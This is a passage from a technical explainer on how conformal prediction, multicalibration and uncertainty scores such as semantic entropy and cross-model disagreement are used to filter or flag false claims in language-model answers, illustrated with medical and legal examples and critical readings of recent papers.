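With 99 examples, no rounding is necessary, and the coverage is exactly 90%. The hospital with 2,000 labelled answers would use the 1,801st smallest required cutoff and get coverage between 90% and 90.05%. The upper limit assumes that no two answers have the same required cutoff. If 95% of a model's answers contain no false claims to begin with, most required cutoffs are 0 and the coverage will be about 95%.

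### Where the proof uses exchangeability

The proof ranks the new answer together with the 99 labelled ones by required cutoff. The new answer's required cutoff is unknown because nobody has labelled its claims. But the theorem assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the new case and the labelled examples would not change their joint probability distribution. The new answer is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, its required cutoff is no higher than the 90th smallest of the labelled ones, and the deletion removes all its false claims.

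This argument holds for any language model and any scores, however poor. Random scores would give the same guarantee, but the cutoff would have to be so high that it would remove most of the true claims too.

An error level of 10% requires at least 9 labelled answers, 1% requires at least 99 and 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the only safe option is to delete everything.

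The 90% is also an average over all the sets of examples the hospital might have drawn. If many hospitals each label 99 answers to the same kinds of question, their coverage will average 90%, but a typical hospital's coverage will be about 3 percentage points above or below that. With 2,000 examples, the typical gap is about 0.7 points. Mohri and Hashimoto had only 50 labelled answers per task. They split these in half 1,000 times, setting the cutoff on one half and measuring coverage on the other. Average coverage matched the target, but the results had a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because 25 answers are too few to measure coverage precisely.

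The two researchers used answers from GPT-4, which wrote biographies, answered questions that people had typed into Google, and solved mathematics problems. They labelled every claim themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They scored a claim mainly by counting how many of five other answers to the same question contained it.

Only 25–30% of the original biographies were free of false claims. Deleting about half of the claims raised this to about 80%. For the Google questions, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the figure by about 15 points, from 78%. For mathematics, deleting about a tenth had a similar effect. The biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy was still usable after it lost his date and place of birth and his award nominations, because it kept his newspaper, his books and his teaching.

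### How 90% can hide 52%

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 questions are common and 50 are rare, and that 92% of the answers to the common questions contain no false claims, but only 52% of the answers to the rare ones do. Then 874 + 26 = 900 answers contain no false claims, so the coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds. But a patient with a rare condition still gets an answer with a false claim almost half the time.

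The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average across all questions, so good results on common questions can make up for bad results on rare ones. A random set of 99 labelled examples would contain about five rare questions, which would have little effect on the 90th-ranked example that sets the cutoff. Five are also too few to set a separate cutoff for rare questions, since a 10% error level requires at least nine. The hospital would have to label about 180 random answers to get nine rare ones, and far more to get a stable cutoff.

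Real models show the same pattern. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) set a single cutoff for eight topics, with a target coverage of 80%. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, coverage was 88% for films but only 65% for artworks. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) reports a simulation that grouped questions by difficulty. A single cutoff gave 90.2% coverage overall but 57.4% in the worst group.

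### Cutoffs that depend on the question

No method can guarantee 90% for every individual question without further assumptions about the data. A particular question may not be among the labelled examples, so they can't show how often a model gets it wrong. A method that had to be safe for all such questions would delete nearly everything. A conditional guarantee is possible for groups chosen in advance, and *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) provides one for language models.

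They start from another way of finding the 90th percentile, which is to choose the common cutoff that minimises a lopsided penalty rather than sort the required cutoffs. Each labelled answer adds 0.9 to the penalty for every point its required cutoff is above the common one, and 0.1 for every point it is below. Raising the common cutoff by a point therefore subtracts 0.9 for each required cutoff above it and adds 0.1 for each one below it. These changes cancel out when 10% of the required cutoffs are above the common one and 90% are below.

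The cutoff can then vary with the question. It might start at 60 and rise by 15 for a rare condition and by 5 for a question about medication, so that a question in both groups gets 80. Minimising the same penalty over all these adjustments produces the 90–10 balance inside every group at once, including groups that overlap. The proof requires the calculation to treat the new answer exactly like the labelled ones. Since the new answer's required cutoff is unknown, the method works out which values would be consistent with the fit and uses the largest. With a small random adjustment, coverage is then exactly 90% in each listed group. This removes more text than before from answers to rare questions and a little less from answers to common ones.

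Cherian and colleagues tested their methods on about 4,300 health questions from four public collections. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and GPT-4o split them into claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo then labelled each claim according to whether a reference answer supported it. Physicians wrote 201 of the reference answers, and the others came from people or language models.

With a 10% error level and a score based on repeated answers, the procedure kept only 24% of the claims on average. The researchers then trained a weighted combination of four scores by simulating the whole procedure, including the cutoff, and adjusting the weights to keep as many claims as possible. This raised the average to 39%, so the patient still loses about three claims in five.

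Their other method lets the error level vary. Filtering at 90% removes almost all of the model's reply to "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", while filtering at 63% keeps almost all of it. For each question, the method therefore predicts the strictest level that would keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports that level with the answer. The reported levels ranged from 50% to 85%, and in tests they matched how often the answers contained no unsupported claims. The theory guarantees such a match within each listed group and band of levels. For example, among answers about medication with a reported level of 70–80%, between 70% and 80% should contain no false claims.

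A reported level is more useful than a fixed guarantee because the hospital can compare it with the answering threshold. But 63% is low, and justifies answering only if an error does less than 1.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good (0.63/0.37). The calculation is also crude because it treats every unsupported claim as equally bad, whether it concerns a drug's dose or the year of its approval.

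In a second experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. The confidence scores were so weak that Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per biography. With a single cutoff, the share of biographies within that limit varied with how many views a person's page received. The conditional cutoffs removed this variation by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

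### Adapting without named groups

Whoever chooses the groups for a conditional guarantee may overlook the one that matters. Rubashevskii and colleagues avoid this by training a small neural network to predict an answer's required cutoff from the question. They divide the scores by the predicted cutoff so that a single cutoff suits both easy and hard questions.

They tested the method on 300 answers for each of the eight topics. Coverage for artworks rose from 65% to 81%, and the average distance from the 80% target across topics fell from 6.5 points to 0.9. The method of Cherian and colleagues, which had the advantage of being given the topic, missed by 2.1 points, always above the target. The adaptive method's formal guarantee still holds only on average across all questions, not within each topic. The good coverage within topics is an experimental result, so a hospital would have to check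 it again on its own questions.

Ye and colleagues vary the cutoff in a different setting, where a model writes several candidate answers and a second model scores them. Their method returns every candidate that passes the cutoff and guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at least one is correct. They tested it with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, using a target of 95%. With a single cutoff, the set contained a correct answer for 95% of problems overall but 80% in the worst of five difficulty groups. A varying cutoff raised the worst group to 88%, still short of the target, and reduced the average set from 4.7 answers to 2.4.

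This guarantee is much less useful to the user than one about a single answer. A set that contains both "you can wait until Monday" and "go to hospital now" will usually include the right advice, but the patient still doesn't know which of the two is right.

A further variant allows for the possibility that the labelled examples are unrepresentative by chance. It aims for a lower error rate than the user asked for, with a margin large enough that the cutoff from this particular set of examples will very probably meet the user's target. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The proof also needs extra assumptions, for example about how smoothly the scores are distributed.

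### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Deleting one step in a chain of reasoning can undermine another. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational assumes that it equals a fraction *p*/*q*, derives *p*² = 2*q*², and concludes that *p*² is even. If software deletes the middle step, nothing supports the conclusion. In 2025, Rubin-Toles and colleagues extended conformal prediction so that it also deletes any step that relies on a deleted one.

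According to Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, filtering claims with hand-designed scores removes up to 60% of the true ones at strict error levels. They train a better score by replacing each yes-or-no decision in the procedure with a smooth approximation, which makes it possible to calculate how a small change in the score affects the result. They use the original procedure for new answers, so the guarantee still holds. In the best cases, the trained score kept 141% more claims on 202 competition mathematics problems and 61% more on a mixed set of 710 questions.

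Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, stop the model's reasoning as soon as the risk score for the steps so far passes the cutoff. At a 10% error level, this kept between 25% and 35% of the steps on three datasets. A method that controls false steps can still make many correct final answers wrong. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered GSM8K questions from the remaining reasoning, 16% of the answers it had originally got right became wrong with early stopping, compared with 70% after deleting steps from the finished reasoning.

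Wang and colleagues' guarantee requires that the risk score never fall as the reasoning gets longer, which is hard to verify. If the score fell, the model might stop at a point that the cutoff wasn't designed for. They add a penalty for each step to keep the score from falling, but they can't compute how large the penalty must be for every possible question, so they estimate it from the labelled examples.

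### Calibration in many groups at once

A hospital could also use labelled examples to attach a probability that an answer is correct, leaving the answer intact. For the 1,000 questions above, a program that reports 90% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, since 900 of the answers are good, but it is badly wrong about the rare ones.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, requires calibration within every group on a list, and the groups can overlap. The usual algorithm looks for the combination of group and reported probability where correction would help most, measured as the combination's share of all questions times the squared gap between reported probability and accuracy. For the rare questions this is 0.05 × (0.90 − 0.52)², or about 0.0072. For the common ones it is 0.95 × (0.90 − 0.92)², or about 0.0004. The algorithm therefore starts with the rare questions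 and changes their reported probability from 90% to 52%. It repeats these steps until the errors in every group are within a tolerance.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses the standard form of this tolerance, which is looser for smaller groups. A group passes if its average squared gap is at most *α* divided by the group's share of all questions (*α* here is the tolerance, not an error level). With *α* = 0.01, the limit for the rare questions is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. Their squared gap is 0.144, so the program that reports 90% for everything already counts as approximately multicalibrated, and the algorithm would not change it. With *α* = 0.005, the limit is 0.1 and the algorithm corrects the program. A buyer told that a product is multicalibrated should therefore ask for the tolerance and the size of the smallest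 group.

Fedorova and colleagues add groups based on the reasoning a model writes before its answer. One group, for instance, contains the answers for which the model considered several plausible options. In one set of computer-security questions, a predictor calibrated by topic gave 87 answers a probability of between 70% and 80%. The average probability was 76%, and 65 of the answers (75%) were correct, but the two figures were close only because errors in two groups cancelled out. Where the model had considered several options, 17 of 34 answers were correct, compared with 48 of the other 53.

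They tested the predictor on answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to four sets of questions. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier error by 4.5% to 15.0%. This error is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Calibration within topics stayed about as good as before. The method requires only that some feature of the written reasoning correlates with errors, even if the reasoning isn't a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

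The theory of multicalibration assumes that each group's accuracy is known. In practice, the algorithm estimates it from labelled examples, and an estimate from 34 answers is rough.

### Answers with little left in them

The most obvious objection to deletion is that an empty answer contains no false claims. A system that deletes everything has 100% coverage. Here is how much text the methods keep:

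| Work | Answers | Target coverage | Text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | GPT-4, biographies | 80% | About half the claims |
| Cherian and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo, health | 90% | 39% of claims |
| Cherian and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo, health | 50–85%, set per question | At least 70% of claims for most questions |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B, eight topics | 80% | 11–21% of claims, depending on topic |
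| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics and general knowledge | 90% | 25–35% of steps |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models, questions and definitions of a claim differ. Much of the loss of correct claims occurs because the scores are poor at picking out false ones. The best score that Rubashevskii and colleagues found for Gemma achieved 0.238 on a measure of this ability, where a random score gets 0.138 and a perfect one gets 1. As a result, their method deletes about 81% of the correct claims.

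Empty answers also raise the coverage because they contain no false claims, just as abstentions lower an error rate counted over all requests. The non-empty answers that a patient can read therefore contain false claims more often than you would expect from the coverage.

Researchers have made several replies to this objection. Better scores help, as the rise from 24% to 39% shows, and better models should too, since all the models in the table are old or small by current standards. A user can also accept a weaker guarantee. Wang and colleagues reverse the guarantee, so that the method keeps every correct step with 90% probability. At that level, an average of about half a false step per answer remained. This might suit a mathematician who can check the steps, but it doesn't suit a patient, because the reversed guarantee doesn't limit false claims.

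### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

If the mix of questions changes, exchangeability fails and the proof no longer applies. Suppose the hospital opens a clinic for rare diseases, and rare questions rise from 5% of the total to 50%. If coverage is 92% for common questions and 52% for rare ones, overall coverage falls from 90% to 72%. The procedure wouldn't reveal this drop, because the hospital doesn't label the new answers.

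Conditional methods solve this part of the problem, because if coverage is 90% in each group separately, it stays at 90% whatever the mix of groups. Cherian and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for kinds of shift that the user specifies in advance. Other researchers give more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new question.

None of this helps when the correct answers change, as when researchers discover a new drug interaction or a court overturns a precedent. A new version of the chatbot also invalidates the old cutoff, since its false claims may score differently. The remedy is to label new examples. How often to do so depends on how fast the answers and the chatbot change, which the theory doesn't cover.

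Fedorova and colleagues suggest that signs of doubt in a model's reasoning may carry over between subjects better than topic groups do. Their predictors transferred reasonably well between the four collections, although each did best on its own collection. But all four tested short factual answers, and advice to patients differs from those more than the collections differ from one another.

### Labels made by another model

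A proper test needs thousands of labelled claims, so most researchers have a language model label them. The guarantee then applies to that model's labels, which may be wrong. Suppose the labelling model finds no false claims in 900 of 1,000 answers, but 45 of those 900 do contain one. If it labelled the other 100 answers correctly, the true coverage is 85.5% rather than 90%.

If the labeller mistakenly marks true claims as false, the cutoff rises and the answers lose more text, but the patient is no less safe. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgments and found that most disagreements were of this kind. This is reassuring, but they checked only 40 claims.

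The health experiment is harder to defend, because GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled claims from its own answers. It compared them with a reference answer, which makes the task closer to reading comprehension than to medicine. But some of the reference answers also came from language models, so an error that the models share could pass as a supported claim. The experiment is good evidence that the statistical method works as the theorem predicts, but much weaker evidence that 90% of the filtered answers were medically correct.

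The theorem allows any definition of a correct claim, including a doctor's verdict. Since 99 examples are enough for a 10% error level and a few hundred give a fairly stable cutoff, a hospital could afford to have doctors label that many. It would need larger numbers of examples mainly to train scores and check many groups.

### True claims that mislead

Deletion can leave a set of true sentences that gives a false impression. When GPT-4 wrote about "John Estes", it listed several people with that name and added that it couldn't tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer in Mohri and Hashimoto omits that warning and describes only Sleepy John Estes, the blues singer. Every remaining sentence may be true, but a reader who meant the American football player gets information about the wrong person.

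The same thing could happen to the patient with chest pain. A reply might contain the claims "most chest pain doesn't come from the heart" and "pain that spreads to the arm needs an ambulance". If the second scores below the cutoff, she sees only the first, and this still counts as a success under the guarantee.

The guarantee assumes that an answer is correct whenever each of its claims is. Cherian and colleagues extend it to other kinds of harm, such as toxic content, but they require that deleting claims never makes an answer worse. A deletion that makes the answer misleading violates this requirement. The methods for reasoning handle one form of the problem, in which a deletion leaves a step without support. They don't cover the deletion of a warning, because a warning qualifies a sentence without supporting it in that sense.

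The original theorem's lower limit of 90% holds even if deleting a claim can turn a good answer into a bad one, as long as the empty answer counts as acceptable. Doctors could therefore judge each shortened version of an answer as a whole, and mark it as bad if it misleads. The required cutoff would then be the lowest one at which the version is acceptable and remains so at every stricter cutoff. Labelling would take more work, because an answer with ten claims can have ten shortened or complete versions to read, and 99 such answers can have 990. This method also counts an empty reply as safe, although abstaining can harm a patient too.

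## Confidence scores and repeated answers

Conformal prediction needs good scores to keep most of the true claims. A good score ranks wrong answers as riskier than right ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has 1.

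Researchers build confidence scores from token probabilities, the confidence expressed in the model's output, the agreement between repeated answers, and how stable an answer is when the prompt or the model's internal state changes slightly.

### Token probabilities

At some points in an answer, a model gives nearly all the probability to one token. At others, it spreads the probability over many. Entropy measures the spread. For probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

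−(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …).

With logarithms to base 10, a single certain token gives an entropy of 0 and ten equally likely tokens give 1.

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) averages this entropy over all the tokens in an answer. It calculates each token's entropy from only the most probable candidates, whose probabilities the model's interface reveals. The average can be low even when the answer contains an invented date. If 19 tokens in a 20-token answer have an entropy of 0 and the last, a year, has 0.6, the average is only 0.03. The paper also gives each token its own risk score, which would point the reader to the year.

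Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris", even though both give the same answer.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The cheapest score is a number that the model writes next to its answer. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared this stated confidence with two measures of agreement. One counts how often a model gives the same answer when it gets the same question again, and the other does so with paraphrases of the question. These are the AUROCs, averaged over 16 models:

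| Test | Stated confidence | Same question repeated | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| Facts in long answers | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| Programming | 0.528 | 0.812 | 0.778 |
| Short factual questions | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| Common sense | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| School statistics | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

Stated confidence was close to useless on all six tests. Repeating the question did much better than stated confidence on four of them. It also did slightly better than paraphrasing the question on all six, perhaps because a paraphrase can change what the question means. Wu and colleagues' score, which measures stability across changed contexts, had a higher AUROC than all three methods.

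### Semantic entropy

The best-known measure of agreement is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen and colleagues applied to hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. It is now a standard baseline for newer methods. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) describes how it works. A program asks a model the same question repeatedly. A smaller language model then compares the answers and groups two together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It is Paris" go together. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers.

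Suppose a program sends the patient's message about her chest pain ten times. Seven replies tell her to go to hospital, two tell her to see her doctor on Monday, and one recommends an antacid. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.108 + 0.140 + 0.100 = 0.348.

Natural logarithms, which many papers use, would give 0.80. Ten replies with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 1 (or 2.30 with natural logarithms).

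The result would also be 0.348 if seven replies advised her to wait and two advised her to go to hospital. Semantic entropy is a single score for the question, so the reply about the antacid gets the same risk score as the seven about the hospital. A program could rank the replies by the share of all replies that fall in the same group.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for confabulations, which are errors that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. The three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai are an example. Vipulanandan and colleagues distinguish confabulations from errors with a stable cause, such as a widespread misconception in the training text or a systematic fault in reasoning.

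Ten answers can also understate how much a model's answers vary. A model that guesses uniformly among 365 birthdays has a semantic entropy of log 365, or 2.56, but an estimate from ten answers can't exceed 1. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) corrects for this with the idea from Turing that underlies the singleton rate. The share of answers whose meaning appeared only once estimates the probability of meanings that haven't appeared at all. This share is 10% for the patient's ten replies and 100% for ten different birthdays. The paper combines this estimate with one based on the similarity between answers, and the combination helps most when there are very few answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) instead keeps sampling answers until its estimate of the entropy is precise enough.

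### The same wrong answer ten times

If a model gives the same false answer ten times, all ten answers fall into one group with a share of 1. Since log 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. This could easily happen to the lawyer. A model may have learned a precedent from thousands of documents written before a higher court reversed it, and it will then cite that precedent every time he asks.

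Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, try to catch such errors by comparing the model with others. The work comes mainly from MIT. They define three quantities:

- Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between two answers from the same model.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between an answer from this model and one from a comparison model.
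- Epistemic uncertainty is total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty. It represents doubt about whether this is the right model to ask.

For example, suppose the similarity is 1 if two answers have the same meaning and 0 if they don't. A model that always cites the reversed case has an aleatoric uncertainty of 0. If a quarter of the other models' answers cite it too, the total uncertainty is 0.75, all of it epistemic.

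For the patient's ten replies, two random draws match with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.46. If the other models always send her to hospital, their answers match this model's 70% of the time, so the total uncertainty is 0.30. The epistemic part is then 0.30 − 0.46 = −0.16, which is an odd value for an uncertainty. Adding the two parts cancels out the model's own variation, so the total is its average disagreement with the comparison models.

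Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) from different developers. The ten tasks were seven kinds of question answering, school mathematics, translation and summarisation. They computed total uncertainty from two answers by each of the five models and aleatoric uncertainty from ten answers by one model, so that both measures used ten answers. A larger Llama model judged which answers were correct.

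Averaged over the five models, total uncertainty had the higher AUROC on every task. The gain was 0.15 on questions that require facts from several documents, 0.14 on questions within a conversation and 0.13 on translation from German. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, where a model gave nearly the same answer each time, the wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than the right ones.

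The benefit was smaller when the score was used to decide which questions to decline. When the models declined the riskiest 20% of questions, switching from aleatoric to total uncertainty raised accuracy by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points on eight tasks and lowered it on the other two. On trivia questions, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.2%, so about three in ten answers were still wrong. On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and an AUROC of 0.58 is not much better than chance, which is 0.5.

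MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* quotes Kimia Hamidieh, the lead author, as saying that using models from different companies worked better than more complex ways of choosing the comparison group. But this doesn't help if all the models learned the same mistake. If they all learned the reversed precedent, for example, the total uncertainty is 0 again. Accuracy fell on two tasks, one of which was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where it dropped from 75.0% to 73.0%. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this result to questions with several valid answers, but shared misconceptions could have the same effect. They accept that similar training data can make the measure underestimate uncertainty.

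The method works best when there is one correct answer. Good summaries of the same article can differ widely, so disagreement between them doesn't indicate an error. The method therefore suits the lawyer's citation much better than the teacher's comments on an essay.

### Changing the question slightly

Another way to test an answer is to disturb the question. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, give a mathematical reason for doing so. We can think of a question as a point on a map and the correct answer as the height of the land there. Rewording the question is like walking along a contour line, where the height stays the same. If the model's estimate changes along the way, its map must be wrong somewhere. For small steps of typical size *σ*, they prove that

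variance of the model's answers ≈ *σ*² *g*² sin² *θ*,

where *g* is the steepness of the model's map and *θ* is the angle between the uphill directions on the model's map and the true one.

The argument doesn't work in reverse. If a model adds 10 metres to every height, all its answers are wrong, but *θ* and the variance are both 0 because the uphill direction is still right everywhere. Similarly, a language model can give the same false answer ten times.

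In practice, the Inv-Entropy method starts with several versions of the question, written by ChatGPT or produced by an algorithm that swaps keywords for related words and recombines the sentences. The model answers each version several times, and a program measures the similarity between every pair of questions and every pair of answers. The score is based on a random walk that starts at one answer and moves to an answer chosen at random, with similar answers more likely to be chosen. The walk then moves in the same way from that answer's question to a question. If *pᵢ* is the probability that a walk starting at answer *i* ends at question *i*, Inv-Entropy is the sum of −*pᵢ* log *pᵢ* over all the versions.

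With ten versions and ten matching answers, each *pᵢ* is about 0.1 and the score is 1. If the answers have nothing in common, the first move always ends where it started, and the second might do so with probability 0.2, which gives a score of 1.4. But if the ten versions were equivalent, the second move would be equally likely to end at any of them, and the score would be 1 whatever the model answered. The measure therefore needs paraphrases that change the meaning slightly, whereas the argument about contour lines assumes that they don't change it at all.

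Song and colleagues report that Inv-Entropy outperformed existing uncertainty measures. In their tests of GPT-3.5-Turbo on five collections of questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy, one of those existing measures, ranged from 0.518 to 0.679, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also propose evaluating an uncertainty score without an answer key, by checking how it changes when the model samples its tokens more randomly. This tests whether the score tracks randomness, but a patient or lawyer also needs it to track whether the answers are correct.

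*Harmonic LLMs are Trustworthy* (Kersting, Vedala and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the payments company Visa, is an early attempt at a geometric criterion. It uses a property of harmonic functions, whose value at any point equals their average over a ball around that point. The researchers add a few invisible control characters to a question in ten different ways and convert the answers into vectors that represent their meaning. Their score, *γ*, is the sine of the angle between the original answer's vector and the average of the other ten vectors.

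GPT-4 gave the same answer every time it was asked "What is 2+2?", and *γ* was 0. Its answers to a trick mathematics problem varied and were all wrong, and *γ* was 0.151. Human ratings of answers from ten models supported the link between low *γ* and trustworthiness. But Kersting and colleagues found a question where *γ* was higher than 0.151 even though every answer was a reasonable version of the truth. A low *γ* is also weak evidence that answers are trustworthy, since a model that answered "Paris" to every question would have a *γ* of 0 because a constant function is harmonic.

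### Disturbing the model itself

Michigan State University describes a method, CCPS (Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability), that makes tiny changes to a model's internal state as it forms an answer, without changing the question. If these changes shift the likely answer, the method assigns low confidence. This is faster than generating many answers. The university reports that CCPS cut calibration error by more than half on average compared with the strongest earlier techniques, in tests that included medical and financial questions.

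A false precedent that the model has learned thoroughly could be as stable as a true one, so one of the researchers goes too far in saying that the method lets a model "know when it doesn't know". The method also requires access to the model's internal state, which a hospital that rents a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

In October 2026, Finance.ua's *Ученые разработали метод, который может научить ИИ говорить «я не знаю»* ("Scientists have developed a method that can teach AI to say 'I don't know'") reported on a University of Miami method tested in 116 experiments. The method, described in Vipulanandan and colleagues' paper, treats the probabilities of the sampled answers mathematically as the state of a quantum system, although it runs on an ordinary computer. It uses formulas from physics for how much a small disturbance changes such a state to estimate how unstable each probability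 is. It then moves the unstable probabilities towards 50%, leaves the stable ones nearly unchanged, and computes the entropy of the meaning groups.

The paper's worked example shows how much such scores depend on details of the calculation. A model answered "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" ten times. It gave Saudi Arabia five times, and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each. By count, Saudi Arabia has a 50% share and the semantic entropy is 0.65. The paper weights each answer by its probability but still counts Saudi Arabia five times, which raises its share to 89% and lowers the entropy to 0.22.

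The paper then reports an entropy of 0.13 after the adjustment and attributes the fall to it. But the two figures come from different formulas. The 0.13 figure is a Rényi entropy, −log(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …). By that formula, the entropy was 0.10 before the adjustment, so the adjustment raised it. The question is also a poor test of hallucination, since Kuwait and Qatar are US allies too.

None of this refutes the experiments, which depend on how the scores rank many questions. They covered four collections of questions and eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, and included compressed versions of the models. The method generally beat semantic entropy and the other baselines, but the paper summarises the results as the share of head-to-head comparisons won, which shows how often the method was better but not by how much. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial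 services don't provide. The news report mentions a further step that estimates the probability of answers the model hasn't yet given, much as *Mind the Unseen Mass* does.

### A benchmark for reasoning models

Most of these tests used short answers. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, so sampling them repeatedly takes a lot of compute. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that need only one answer. The researchers, some of whom had also worked on CCPS, considered it impractical for reasoning thousands of tokens long.

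They collected 347,496 answers, with the reasoning, from six open models of 4 to 33 billion parameters. The confidence estimators were small programs trained on 10,000 questions from ten collections, including medical and law exams. The 51,951 test questions came from six other collections:

| Subject | Collection | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Law | LegalBench | 21,167 |
| General knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 11,987 |
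| General reasoning | BBH | 6,509 |
| Medicine | MedMCQA | 6,150 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 5,000 |
| Finance | FinQA | 1,138 |

A program marked the multiple-choice answers, and GPT-5-nano judged the other answers. The researchers discarded about 6.5% of the output, mostly because it was empty or stuck in a loop. For the smallest model, they had usable answers to only 44,409 of the test questions.

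The estimators used different information about the same answers. Some used the model's internal state at the end of each chunk of reasoning, treating the chunks separately, as a sequence, or as a connected graph. Another used token probabilities. Two used only the text of the reasoning, and one of these had an extra component to represent how the text divides into chunks. The table gives each estimator's AUROC and calibration error, which is the average gap between reported confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence.

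| Information used | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Internal state, one chunk at a time | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Internal state, chunks in sequence | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| Internal state, simple graph | 0.653 | 0.150 |
| Internal state, detailed graph | 0.656 | 0.175 |
| Text of the reasoning | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Text of the reasoning, with chunks | 0.670 | 0.148 |

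Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that there is a persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration, because no method is best at both. Their figures support this only weakly, since the best-calibrated method has an AUROC just 0.002 below the highest, a far smaller gap than the variation between models. More strikingly, every method is mediocre at both. The best ranking puts a right answer above a wrong one only about two times in three, and the best-calibrated confidence is off by an average of 15 percentage points. More complicated designs didn't reliably help, which suggests that the internal states the researchers extracted don't contain enough information about correctness.

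It is more worrying that the estimator with the highest AUROC flagged only 29% of the wrong answers, and stated confidence flagged 14%. Calibration was worst in medicine, where accuracy barely rose with reported confidence for nearly all the methods, so a patient would learn almost nothing from a high score. The researchers warn against using these scores to approve answers without human review. They left out repeated sampling because of its cost, so their benchmark can't show whether it would have done better.

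### Why a good ranking gives no safe cutoff

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when they are badly calibrated. In Wu and colleagues' test on short factual questions, agreement across repeated answers had a fairly good AUROC of 0.792 but a calibration error of 39 percentage points. Someone who answered whenever at least 90% of the repetitions agreed would have had little idea of the actual error rate.

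The error rate above a cutoff also depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Suppose a cutoff stops 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 20 wrong and 810 right answers get through, and the error rate is 2.4%. If the hospital opens its clinic for rare diseases and 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 100 wrong and 450 right answers get through. The error rate is now 18%, even though the cutoff stops the same percentages of wrong and right answers as before.

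Vipulanandan and colleagues give another reason to distrust a single cutoff. Their adjustment changed the entropy most for questions scoring roughly between 0.25 and 0.75, where a cutoff would often lie. The patient's question, at 0.348, falls in that range, so a small change in the method could move it across the cutoff.

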